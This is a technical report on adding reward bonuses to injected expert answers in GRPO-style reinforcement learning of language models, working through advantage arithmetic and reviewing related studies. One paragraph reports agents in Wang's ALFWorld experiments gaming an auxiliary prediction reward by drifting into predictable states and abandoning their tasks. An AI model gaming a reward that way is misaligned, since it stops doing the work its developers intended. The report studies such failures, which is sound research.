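# Reward bonuses for injected corrective samples in policy-gradient training of language models

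## What an injected sample is and where a bonus enters the update

Developers often finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model grades each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This works poorly on tasks where the model never succeeds, because there is no good attempt to reinforce. One remedy is to add a correct answer from another source, called an injected corrective sample, to the training batch. Developers can also give this sample a reward bonus, which is extra reward on top of what the grader gives it.

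### From a graded answer to a change in the weights

The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, or the whole trajectory if the model is an agent that acts in many steps. Policy-gradient training samples rollouts and scores them. It then raises the probability of rollouts that scored above a reference level, called the baseline, and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

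Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the founding rule of this family and named it REINFORCE. In present-day notation, for a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a baseline $m(x)$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - m(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

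The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer $y$ more likely. The bracket before it is the advantage, which sets the sign and size of the update along that direction. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments the model writes in), so the same advantage applies to every token, including those in the bad steps of a good answer.

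Williams proved that these updates point, on average, along the true gradient of the expected reward, provided that the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and an equal push on every answer therefore cancels out. The baseline reduces noise. The proof also requires the answers to be sampled from the policy itself, and injected answers are not.

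Even ordinary training violates that assumption slightly, because the weights change between when an answer is written and the last update that uses it. Multiplying the update by the importance ratio restores the right average. This ratio is the policy's current probability for a token or answer, divided by the probability under the distribution that produced it. But Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, note that the ratio for a whole answer can grow or shrink exponentially with length, so most implementations settle for a ratio per token.

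Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to keep one batch from moving the policy too far. Once a token's ratio has left the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ (they suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$) in the direction its advantage favours, its gradient drops to zero. If the ratio has left the interval in the other direction, the gradient still applies and pushes the ratio back.

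The method of Schulman and colleagues, PPO, estimates its baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

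Every token of answer $i$ gets the same $A_i$, and the rest of the update keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. The group mean technically violates Williams's condition because it includes the answer's own reward. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, the only effect would be a smaller step, seven eighths of full size for a group of eight.

In a group of eight with one right answer, graded 1, and seven wrong ones, graded 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives +2.47 instead; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.) With four right and four wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reinforces a lone success unusually strongly,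 an effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among GRPO's biases.

### Eight wrong answers

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean, every numerator and the standard deviation are 0, so the advantage is formally 0/0. Shen and colleagues describe the two usual ways to handle this, which are to add a small constant to the denominator or to skip the group. Both leave every advantage at zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

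*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives a real example of an all-fail group, from a policy that could call a code interpreter. Four of the eight rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth stopped after one failed call. The other three kept running code up to the limit of eight turns, then settled on a dynamic program with a wrong state. A human teacher could use much of this to correct the policy, but GRPO's gradient on that prompt is exactly zero, and the standard filter would have discarded the group.

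If the policy's success rate on a prompt is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, a group of eight is all wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$. That is 17% at $p = 0.2$, 66% at $p = 0.05$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to identify 0.2 to 0.8 as the range of $p$ where at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

Training logs support this, though most of the figures also include all-right groups. In the standard GRPO run analysed in *EP-GRPO* (2026), on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, 9,922 of 16,882 training steps produced a group with no variance in reward, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% of groups at the worst point of training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports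 the same collapse outside mathematics, where it persists throughout training in agents that operate a phone's interface. Adding a correct answer to an all-right group changes nothing unless the answer carries a bonus, so these totals overstate how many groups injection could help.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of all-wrong groups (problems on which every rollout failed) across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. This strong correlation is only weak evidence that all-wrong groups harm performance, because a worse model will fail completely on more problems whatever the reason it is worse.

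Injection is one of several remedies. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends replacing the binary reward with a graded one, or using an algorithm that discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward. A graded reward can rank eight failures, and discarding the group saves computation, but neither provides a correct solution to a policy that has none. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, argue that this is the case that matters, because reinforcement learning can make a policy reliable on a problem it solves one time in a hundred but struggles when the policy never solves it. Injection replaces one of the eight wrong answers with a correct one from outside the policy. Before any bonus is added, the advantages are the same as for the lone success above, +2.65 for the injected answer and −0.38 for each of the others.

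### Where the corrective answer comes from

An injected sample is any trajectory in the batch that the policy did not produce from the bare prompt. It is corrective if it is meant to replace or repair a failed rollout. These samples come from four sources, which differ in how far the text is from what the policy would write.

The simplest injected sample is a complete answer by a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues describe the basic method, which replaces $M$ of the policy's own $G$ rollouts with expert demonstrations and computes a single mean and standard deviation over all $G$ rewards. LUFFY is a well-known example. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a dataset whose expert answers come from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

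A teacher can also repair the failed rollout, keeping the sound part and rewriting from the error onwards. Zhong and colleagues do something close to this. They give the policy the opening of an expert's reasoning and let it finish, and if the answer is wrong, they substitute the expert's full text. This discards the whole failed continuation, so it is replacement more than repair. The survey by Shen and colleagues does use the phrase "trajectory repair", but for models that check and revise their own attempts without a teacher.

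Help can instead go into the prompt, as a hint, a critique or a reference solution, and the policy then writes the answer in its own words. Zhang and colleagues built their method on this approach. To test the reasoning behind it, they measured perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model, per token) on 300 problems at several points in training. The experts' solutions had the highest perplexity throughout, and the policy's unaided answers had the lowest. Answers written with help had perplexity much closer to that of the unaided answers. They conclude that helped answers remain fundamentally on-policy, that is, drawn from the current policy.

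Zhong and colleagues reject that label for their own variant, which gives the policy the opening of an expert's answer. The opening leads the policy to states it would rarely reach from the prompt alone, and they measured clearly lower probabilities for tokens written after it than for ordinary rollout tokens. They also keep only the continuations that turn out correct, which skews the sample further. They are right by the definition of an injected sample, which is based on the bare prompt. Still, the perplexity measurements suggest that a helped answer can be considerably more likely under the policy than an expert's.

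Injected samples for agents can also come from humans. An operator watches the agent work, takes over when it goes wrong, and then either hands back control or finishes the task. The resulting trajectory contains both the agent's actions and the human's, and the human's actions have no recorded probabilities from which to compute an importance ratio.

### Five places to favour it

Leaving clipping aside, one token of an injected sample contributes to the update

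$$c \cdot w \cdot \rho_t \cdot A(r+b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $r$ is the grader's reward, $b$ a bonus, $A$ the advantage computed from their sum, $\rho_t$ the importance ratio, $w$ a weight in the loss and $c$ the number of copies in the batch. A developer who wants the sample to count for more can turn any of these up.

- **Reward.** The developer adds $b$ to $r$ before computing the advantage. The bonus then also raises the group mean against which the policy's own answers are measured, and the division by the standard deviation can shrink it or cancel it.
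- **Advantage.** The reward stays as it is, and the developer multiplies $A$ or overwrites it with a chosen value.
- **Importance ratio.** An expert's probabilities are usually unavailable, and Zhong and colleagues describe the common practice of setting them to 1. The ratio then equals the policy's own probability, so a token to which the policy gives 5% receives a twentieth of the full gradient. Their replacement divides by the policy's probability or by 0.1, whichever is larger, and the same token receives half: ten times as much, with the reward untouched.
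- **Loss weight.** Zhong and colleagues multiply the whole loss on injected tokens by a coefficient $\alpha$. The weight can also hide in an average. Zhang and colleagues average the loss over unaided answers and over helped answers separately and add the two, so a single helped answer in a group of eight would weigh seven times as much as each of the others.
- **Copies.** Two copies of an answer give twice the gradient, and if both sit in the group they shift its mean as well.

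Only the first of these is a reward bonus in the strict sense, and this report calls it an explicit bonus. The rest are implicit bonuses. For a correct answer, an explicit bonus and a loss weight can have the same effect. With reward 1 and a baseline fixed at 0, for example, a bonus of 0.5 and a loss weight of 1.5 produce the same update. But if the injected answer is wrong, with reward 0 and a baseline of 0.25, its advantage is −0.25. No positive loss weight can change that sign, whereas a bonus of 0.5 raises the advantage to +0.25, so the update trains the policy to produce the wrong answer. Either kind of bonus may also be source-based, meaning that the sample receives it because of its origin, and the same text would receive less credit if the policy wrote it unaided.

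Yao and colleagues provide some theory for the implicit kind of bonus. Giving high-reward samples extra weight breaks the assumptions of the standard policy-gradient argument, but they derive group-relative REINFORCE without assuming anything about where the samples came from, so they treat such weighting as a legitimate way to steer the update. They also construct an example with only three possible actions to show that the unmodified algorithm can still converge to an inferior policy when the data is badly chosen.

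Zhang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues grade injected answers with the same reward function as the policy's own answers and add no bonus $b$, so their experiments provide evidence about injection and implicit weighting, but not about explicit bonuses. An explicit bonus changes the training objective from earning $r$ to earning $r+b$. With or without a bonus, the injected sample is off-policy, so the average update no longer follows the true gradient unless an importance ratio corrects it. For an expert's text, that ratio is often unknown or so extreme that it destabilises training.

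## How group normalisation changes the effect of a bonus

A bonus added to the reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation before GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. These two steps together are called standardisation, and subtracting the mean alone is called mean-centring. Under standardisation, an explicit bonus often leaves the injected sample's advantage unchanged. When the bonus does raise that advantage, most of the increase is offset by lower advantages for the policy's own correct answers.

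As an example, a group of eight might contain seven rollouts and one injected answer. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The injected answer is correct and carries a bonus $b$, so it earns $1+b$. The advantages can be calculated from GRPO's formula, and experiments are needed only to find out how much the differences matter in training. The evidence on that is indirect because the relevant studies either add another kind of reward to the policy's own rollouts or inject samples without a bonus.

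### When the seven rollouts all agree

Suppose all seven rollouts fail. The mean is $(1+b)/8$, so the injected answer lies $7(1+b)/8$ above it and each failure lies $(1+b)/8$ below. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,(1+b)/8$. The factor $1+b$ appears in all of these and cancels:

$$A_{\text{injected}} = \frac{7(1+b)/8}{\sqrt{7}\,(1+b)/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx +2.65, \qquad A_{\text{failed}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx -0.38.$$

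When every sampled answer in a group fails, an explicit bonus of 0, 1 or 100 for the injected answer produces the same update. These all-fail groups are the main reason for injecting answers.

A bonus also seems to serve little purpose here. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, in a group with two reward levels, a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right answers. A lone correct answer therefore already gets the largest advantage possible in such a group. The paper criticises this because a rollout that is right by luck also gets this weight, and an injected answer that reaches the right result by bad reasoning would get it too.

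The bonus also cancels when the injected answer is wrong. If a wrong answer receives the bonus, its reward is $b$, the other seven rewards are 0, and the common factor is $b$ instead of $1+b$. The advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. A developer who gives the bonus without checking the answer therefore trains the policy towards a wrong answer as strongly as towards a correct one. Without the bonus, all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would produce no update.

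Now suppose all seven rollouts are correct. Without a bonus, every advantage is zero, which is reasonable because the policy has nothing to learn from the grader on this prompt. With any $b$ above zero, the injected answer lies $7b/8$ above the mean, each rollout lies $b/8$ below it, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,b/8$. This time $b$ cancels, so the injected answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the policy's seven correct answers gets −0.38, the same as if all seven had been wrong.

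He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with plain GRPO and found that 15.2% of its groups were all correct and 24.8% were all wrong. If a developer injected an answer with a bonus into every group, the all-correct groups, which otherwise give no learning signal, would push the policy away from its own correct answers.

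Making the bonus smaller does not help until it is nearly zero, because the advantages shrink only when $\sqrt{7}\,b/8$ becomes comparable to $\epsilon$, the small constant in the denominator. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, they fall to half their size at a bonus of about 0.000003. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for small extra rewards on a model's own answers. If the answers in a group all agree and the extra rewards differ, the coefficient on those rewards cancels once it is well above the constant. The paper also warns that capping the extra reward so that it never reverses the ranking of right and wrong answers does not cap its effect on the advantages, and this applies to bonuses as well.

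Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a training failure caused by this effect. The main experiments train agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where success pays 10 and failure 0. Wang added a small reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, for improvement in how well the agent predicted its next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, little else varied, so standardisation amplified this reward. The agents drifted into situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. The final success rate was 1% or less at coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, against 49.5% for the same training without the prediction reward. The amplified advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 across these coefficients.

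Those advantages are larger than 2.65 because the training code pooled every step of every trajectory into one group of up to 200 members. A standardised score in a group of 200 can reach about 14. Developers who inject whole trajectories into agent training should check which unit their code normalises over, since it limits the advantage a single rewarded step can get.

The collapse does not carry over directly to injected samples, because Wang's agents could earn the prediction reward by behaving differently, whereas no rollout can earn a bonus reserved for injected text. A closer comparison is the control run that replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4% in that run, though the agent never collapsed completely. So a small reward unrelated to the task can do harm through standardisation even when the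 agent cannot game it. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint in which many runs used one random seed and all runs used a quarter of the usual training budget, but the cancellation behind the result is simple algebra.

### When some rollouts succeed and others fail

In a mixed group the size of $b$ does matter. Let $k$ of the policy's rollouts be correct and $w$ wrong, with $k + w = 7$. The mean is $(1+b+k)/8$, so before any division the distances from the mean are

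$$\text{injected: } \frac{w+7b}{8}, \qquad \text{own correct: } \frac{w-b}{8}, \qquad \text{own wrong: } -\frac{1+b+k}{8}.$$

The policy's own correct answers have a positive advantage only while the bonus $b$ is smaller than $w$, the number of wrong rollouts in the group. If $b$ exceeds $w$, the update makes those answers less likely. This limit is the same for any group size, and dividing the advantages by the standard deviation does not change it, because their signs stay the same. If $M$ injected answers each carry the bonus, the limit falls to $w/M$.

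With three correct and four wrong rollouts, the standardised advantages are:

| Bonus $b$ | Injected answer | Each own correct answer | Each own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.61 | +0.75 | −0.96 |
| 1 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 2 | +2.32 | +0.26 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +2.53 | 0.00 | −0.63 |

The injected answer's advantage never exceeds +2.65, however large the bonus $b$ is. As $b$ grows, every mixed group approaches the pattern of the all-fail group, with the injected answer at +2.65 and the other seven at −0.38, whether those seven were right or wrong.

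This happens because standardisation fixes the sum of the eight squared advantages at 8 (ignoring $\epsilon$), so a bonus can only change how that total is divided among the answers. In the table, the injected answer's share rises from an eighth when $b = 0$ to almost half when $b = 1$. Most of that increase comes from the policy's own correct answers, whose combined share falls from three eighths to about a ninth.

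The bonus needed to make a correct rollout's advantage negative is smallest on prompts that the policy already handles well. With six correct rollouts and one wrong, any bonus above 1 gives all six correct answers a negative advantage. On hard prompts this takes a larger bonus, but the advantage still falls substantially. If only one of the seven rollouts is correct, its advantage is +1.73 without a bonus and +0.90 with $b = 1$. The bonus roughly halves the reinforcement of the policy's own correct answer, while the injected answer's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.33.

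Giving the bonus to every correct answer, whatever its source, would remove the unfairness but also the bonus's effect. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for methods that give each correct rollout the same extra reward $C$. Correct answers then earn $1+C$ and wrong ones earn 0, and the factor $1+C$ cancels when the rewards are standardised. A fixed bonus for correct injected answers therefore has an effect only if the policy's own correct answers do not receive it.

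*RePO* (2026) describes a method that injects without a bonus, and its rule for when to inject happens to avoid most of this problem. The policy rewrites an outside solution in its own style, and the rewritten answer replaces a poor rollout only if much of the group has failed. GRPO then standardises the whole group as usual. Adding a bonus would have no effect in groups where every rollout failed. In the other groups that receive an injection, it would weaken the reinforcement of the policy's few correct rollouts, as in the example with one correct rollout.

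### Centring without division

Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the distances given above. In the all-fail group, the injected answer gets +0.875 and each failure −0.125 when $b = 0$, and these become +1.75 and −0.25 when $b = 1$. Here the bonus does change the update, but it multiplies the whole group's update by $1+b$, which is the same as raising the learning rate on this prompt. Setting $b = 1$ therefore doubles the push against the failures as well as the push towards the injected answer.

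In the all-correct group, the injected answer gets an advantage of $7b/8$ and each of the policy's answers gets $-b/8$. The policy's correct answers are still penalised, but the developer now controls the size of the penalty. A bonus of 0.1 gives them −0.0125, a thirtieth of what standardisation would give them. In the group with three correct and four wrong rollouts, a bonus of 1 moves the injected answer from +0.5 to +1.375, the correct rollouts from +0.5 to +0.375 and the wrong ones from −0.5 to −0.625. The correct rollouts' advantages still turn negative when $b$ exceeds the number of wrong rollouts.

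When Wang switched off only the division and kept the prediction reward, final success rose from about 1% to 51.6%. A run with mean-centring and no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so without the division the reward did no harm but did not help either. Keeping the division and dropping all-fail groups from the update also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. Dropping those groups would not suit injected samples, because that is where they are needed.

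*MAG* (2026) injects real samples without dividing by the standard deviation, though again without a bonus. Its web-browsing agent produces six rollouts per task, to which up to two stored expert trajectories are added. If all six rollouts fail and one expert trajectory is added, the expert trajectory gets an advantage of +0.86 and each failure gets −0.14. *MAG* describes leaving out the division as a way to keep a lone success at its full magnitude. However, the standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is never above 0.5, so dividing by it would have increased the lone success's advantage to +2.45. The benefit of mean-centring alone is that a small difference in reward stays a small difference in advantage.

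### Adding the bonus after normalisation

A developer can also leave the group statistics alone and add the bonus to the finished advantage. Strictly this is an implicit bonus, because it no longer touches the reward. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, do this with a bonus for novelty. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compare it with other correct answers to the same prompt. An answer's novelty $n_i$ is 1 minus its highest similarity to any of them, and wrong answers get $n_i = 0$. The advantage becomes

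$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \gamma\, n_i,$$

where the fraction counts as zero if all the rewards are equal.

If the same rule added a fixed bonus of 1 to a correct injected answer, that answer would get an advantage of +3.65 in the all-fail group, and the failures would stay at −0.38. With three correct and four wrong rollouts, the injected answer would get +2, and the rest would keep +1 and −1. In the all-correct group, it would get +1, and the policy's own answers would stay at zero. The bonus does not lower the advantage of the policy's correct answers, whatever its size, and a wrong injected answer gets no bonus because only correct answers qualify.

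Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and compared the novelty bonus with plain GRPO on six benchmarks. Average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts (pass@16) rose from 66.4% to 70.6%. Size matters again once the bonus escapes the division. In a sweep that also used the method's second component, which restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions, they measured:

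| $\gamma$ | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

With the largest coefficient, the model did worse than plain GRPO on both measures. These results support a bonus that any of the policy's own correct answers can earn by being different. The experiments did not include injected samples, and Hu and colleagues use algebra to argue for their placement of the bonus but did not test the alternative.

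Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, compared adding a bonus before and after dividing by the group's standard deviation, though for a different kind of bonus. Their training has no correct labels. It rewards the most frequent answer in the group, which tends to make the policy give one answer every time, so they add a bonus for rare answers. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. The majority answer's reward is higher by 1, and the rare answer's bonus is higher by $\log 7 \approx 1.95$, so a bonus added before the division favours the rare answer overall if its coefficient exceeds $1/1.95 \approx 0.51$. The division increases the majority answer's reward advantage to about 3.02, so a bonus added afterwards needs a coefficient of about 1.55 (or 1.375 if the policy has not yet collapsed).

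Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems gave results consistent with this. With a coefficient of 0.6, adding the bonus before the division left at most 1.9% of the measured problems collapsed onto one answer. Adding the same bonus after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed, little better than the 66% to 79% with no bonus. Compared with no bonus, adding the bonus before the division raised the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 samples from 56.1% to 71.0%, but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%.

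A bonus for injected samples is not necessarily stronger when added before the division by the group's standard deviation, even if a rarity bonus is. The rarity bonus goes to the answer with the lower reward, so it has to overcome a gap. A bonus for a correct injected answer goes to a sample that already has the highest reward. When all the model's own answers fail, this bonus has no effect if added before the division and its full effect if added after. For both kinds of bonus, a coefficient tuned for one placement cannot be reused for the other, because it is in units of reward before the division and units of advantage after it.

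GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group. Adding a bonus after normalisation makes the sum positive, so the update reinforces more than it suppresses. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, studied this imbalance in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on competitive programming. Weighting successes more heavily than failures made the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers) fall faster. Part of their explanation is that a policy's correct answers resemble one another, so reinforcing them narrows the policy. An injected expert answer may resemble none of them, so its effect on entropy could differ, but their runs contained no injected samples to test this.

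### Normalising injected samples separately

If the trouble comes from comparing injected samples with the policy's own, a developer could stop comparing them. *Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective* (Tan and Li, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers all earn the same reward and samples new ones. The paper offers only theory and leaves experiments to future work, so both schemes are untested. Part of the theory is also doubtful. It treats a point where the combined gradient is zero as one where the rollouts' gradient and the injected samples' gradient are both zero, but two nonzero gradients can cancel.

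One scheme standardises the rewards of the rollouts and the injected samples separately, so a bonus on the injected samples cannot lower the advantages of the policy's own correct answers. But a fixed bonus then has no effect, because it raises every injected sample's reward and their mean by the same amount. If all the injected samples are correct, as filtered demonstrations would be, their rewards are equal, so they have zero advantage and contribute no gradient. The same is true whenever there is only one injected sample. Separate standardisation therefore makes sense only when the injected samples come from a guide that is sometimes wrong.

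The other scheme compares the injected samples with the policy's wrong answers and puts the policy's correct answers in a separate group. With three correct and four wrong rollouts, the injected answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5, whatever the size of the bonus. With rewards of 0 and 1, however, the correct rollouts all have the same reward, so their advantage is zero. The scheme therefore avoids pushing down the policy's correct answers, but it also stops reinforcing them.

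The table below compares the options for a correct injected answer with a bonus of 1. Each cell lists the injected answer first, then the policy's correct answers, then its wrong ones, omitting any kind the group lacks.

| Treatment of the bonus | All seven wrong | Three correct, four wrong | All seven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, standardised | +2.65, −0.38 | +1, +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Before standardisation | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.98, +0.54, −0.90 | +2.65, −0.38 |
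| Mean-centring only | +1.75, −0.25 | +1.38, +0.38, −0.63 | +0.88, −0.13 |
| After standardisation | +3.65, −0.38 | +2, +1, −1 | +1, 0 |
| Pooled with wrong answers only | +2.65, −0.38 | +2, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Assigning the advantage directly is a simpler way to avoid the group statistics. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) inject wrong answers that the policy gives when the important part of an image is blacked out, to teach it to look at the image. Each injected answer gets a negative advantage equal in size to the smallest advantage among the ordinary rollouts, whose own advantages do not change. The same method with a positive advantage would suit a correct injected answer and let the developer set its influence exactly. The experiments concern penalties for wrong answers, so they do not measure how well this would work.

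### Rewards with no answer attached

He et al. drop the injected text and keep only its effect on the statistics. When too many groups in a batch have identical rewards, their method, AVSPO, adds virtual rewards to those groups before computing the mean and standard deviation. These virtual rewards don't belong to any answer, so they contribute no gradient themselves.

In an all-wrong group the virtual rewards run from 0.1 downwards, and in an all-correct group they are spread between 0 and 1. If half the groups in the batch are uniform, the formula adds six virtual rewards to a group of eight. Each of the eight real answers then gets an advantage of about −0.73 if they were all wrong and +0.73 if they were all correct. The 0.1 doesn't affect these values because it cancels, just as $b$ does. In an all-correct group, the virtual rewards therefore push the policy's correct answers up, whereas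 an injected sample with a bonus pushes them down. In an all-wrong group, the policy learns to avoid eight wrong answers but sees no correct one.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, AVSPO scored 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. He et al. also report that the share of uniform groups fell from 28–45% to 11–18%, but accuracy is better evidence, because adding unequal rewards to a group automatically gives it variance. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, over five seeds, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 58.6% with GRPO, 60.8% with virtual rewards only in all-correct groups, 63.2% with them only in all-wrong groups, and 67.2% with them in both. On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, AVSPO reached 74.1%, compared with 67.1% for dropping the uniform groups.

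The gain from all-wrong groups is surprising, because training on them only suppresses responses, and it may not last. Decugis and colleagues found that training weighted towards suppressing failures learns fast at first but later degrades, as the changes to the weights concentrate in a single direction. The runs by He and colleagues lasted only 500 steps. Their GRPO baseline is also odd, because it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 86.3% before training to 65.3%. AVSPO lowered it to 69.7%. Even with virtual rewards, five of the six models ended below their untrained GSM8K score, so the advantage over GRPO on that benchmark mostly reflects less damage from training.

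## How a bonus biases what the model learns

The advantages worked out so far describe a single update. Over many updates, a bonus also changes which answers the policy prefers, and the policy can end up writing an answer that the grader scores lower than the one it started with. A short algebraic derivation shows this exactly. The experimental evidence is less direct, because no experiment discussed here used an explicit bonus for injected samples. The existing results concern supervised training on demonstrations, or rewards for a policy's own rollouts.

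### The bonus as an imitation loss

Let $\mu$ be the source of the injected answers, such as a stronger model or a set of human demonstrations. Without an importance ratio or group normalisation, and with a fixed baseline $m$, the injected answers contribute

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r+b-m)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r-m)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

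The last term does not contain the reward. It is $b$ times the gradient of the average log-likelihood of the source's answers, which is the quantity that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises. A bonus of 0.5 therefore adds an imitation loss of weight 0.5 on every injected answer that receives it, whether the answer is good or bad. Yao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline for off-policy samples also adds an imitation term. *Probing to Refine* (2026) adds an imitation loss explicitly, rather than through a reward bonus, by training on a teacher's responses alongside a GRPO-type objective.

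Adding the same amount to the reward of all the policy's own rollouts does not change the expected gradient, just as subtracting a baseline does not. A bonus on injected answers does change the expected gradient, unless their source already writes exactly as the policy does. Under mean-centring in a group of eight, a bonus of $b$ on one injected answer lowers the advantage of each of the policy's own rollouts by $b/8$. The effect of these reductions cancels out on average, leaving an imitation loss of weight $7b/8$ on the injected answer.

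The first term on the right also trains the model to imitate the injected answer wherever $r$ exceeds $m$. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that the positive part of the GRPO loss, leaving aside clipping and division by the standard deviation, is an SFT loss with successful rollouts in place of expert answers. Unlike the bonus term, the first term depends on the grade and shrinks as the policy's own rewards approach the injected answer's.

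An exact importance ratio for the whole answer gives a very different result. The source's probability then cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = b\,\nabla \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mu(y \mid x) > 0\big].$$

An exact correction removes the bias mostly by removing the effect of the bonus, because it turns the bonus into a reward for any answer the source could produce. If the source is a language model sampled without restrictions, it gives every string some probability, so every answer receives the bonus and the average effect is zero. If the source is one fixed demonstration, the policy receives $b$ only when it reproduces the demonstration word for word. The gradient is then proportional to the probability of doing so, which is about $10^{-23}$ for a 500-token text if the policy gives each token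 a probability of 90%.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the demonstration, multiplied by a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$. This weight cancels the policy's tiny probability of producing the demonstration, and it also makes SFT push hardest on text to which the policy assigns low probability. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence and describes SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, with extremely sparse reward and high variance.

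Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the remedy Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's loss by the policy's probability for that token. Injection methods get the same weighting when they set an expert's unknown token probabilities to 1, so the experiments give some idea of how much the weighting of an imitation loss matters. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Ordinary SFT raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the reweighted loss raised it to 31.6%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the reweighted loss raised it to 27.1%. Imitating correct solutions can therefore make a model worse at solving problems. However, those runs used only demonstrations. In a mixed batch, the policy's own graded rollouts would counteract some of the damage.

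### Paying for the source instead of the answer

A reward function assigns a number to each pair of prompt and answer. A source-based bonus also depends on where the answer came from, so the policy is not learning to maximise a fixed reward function.

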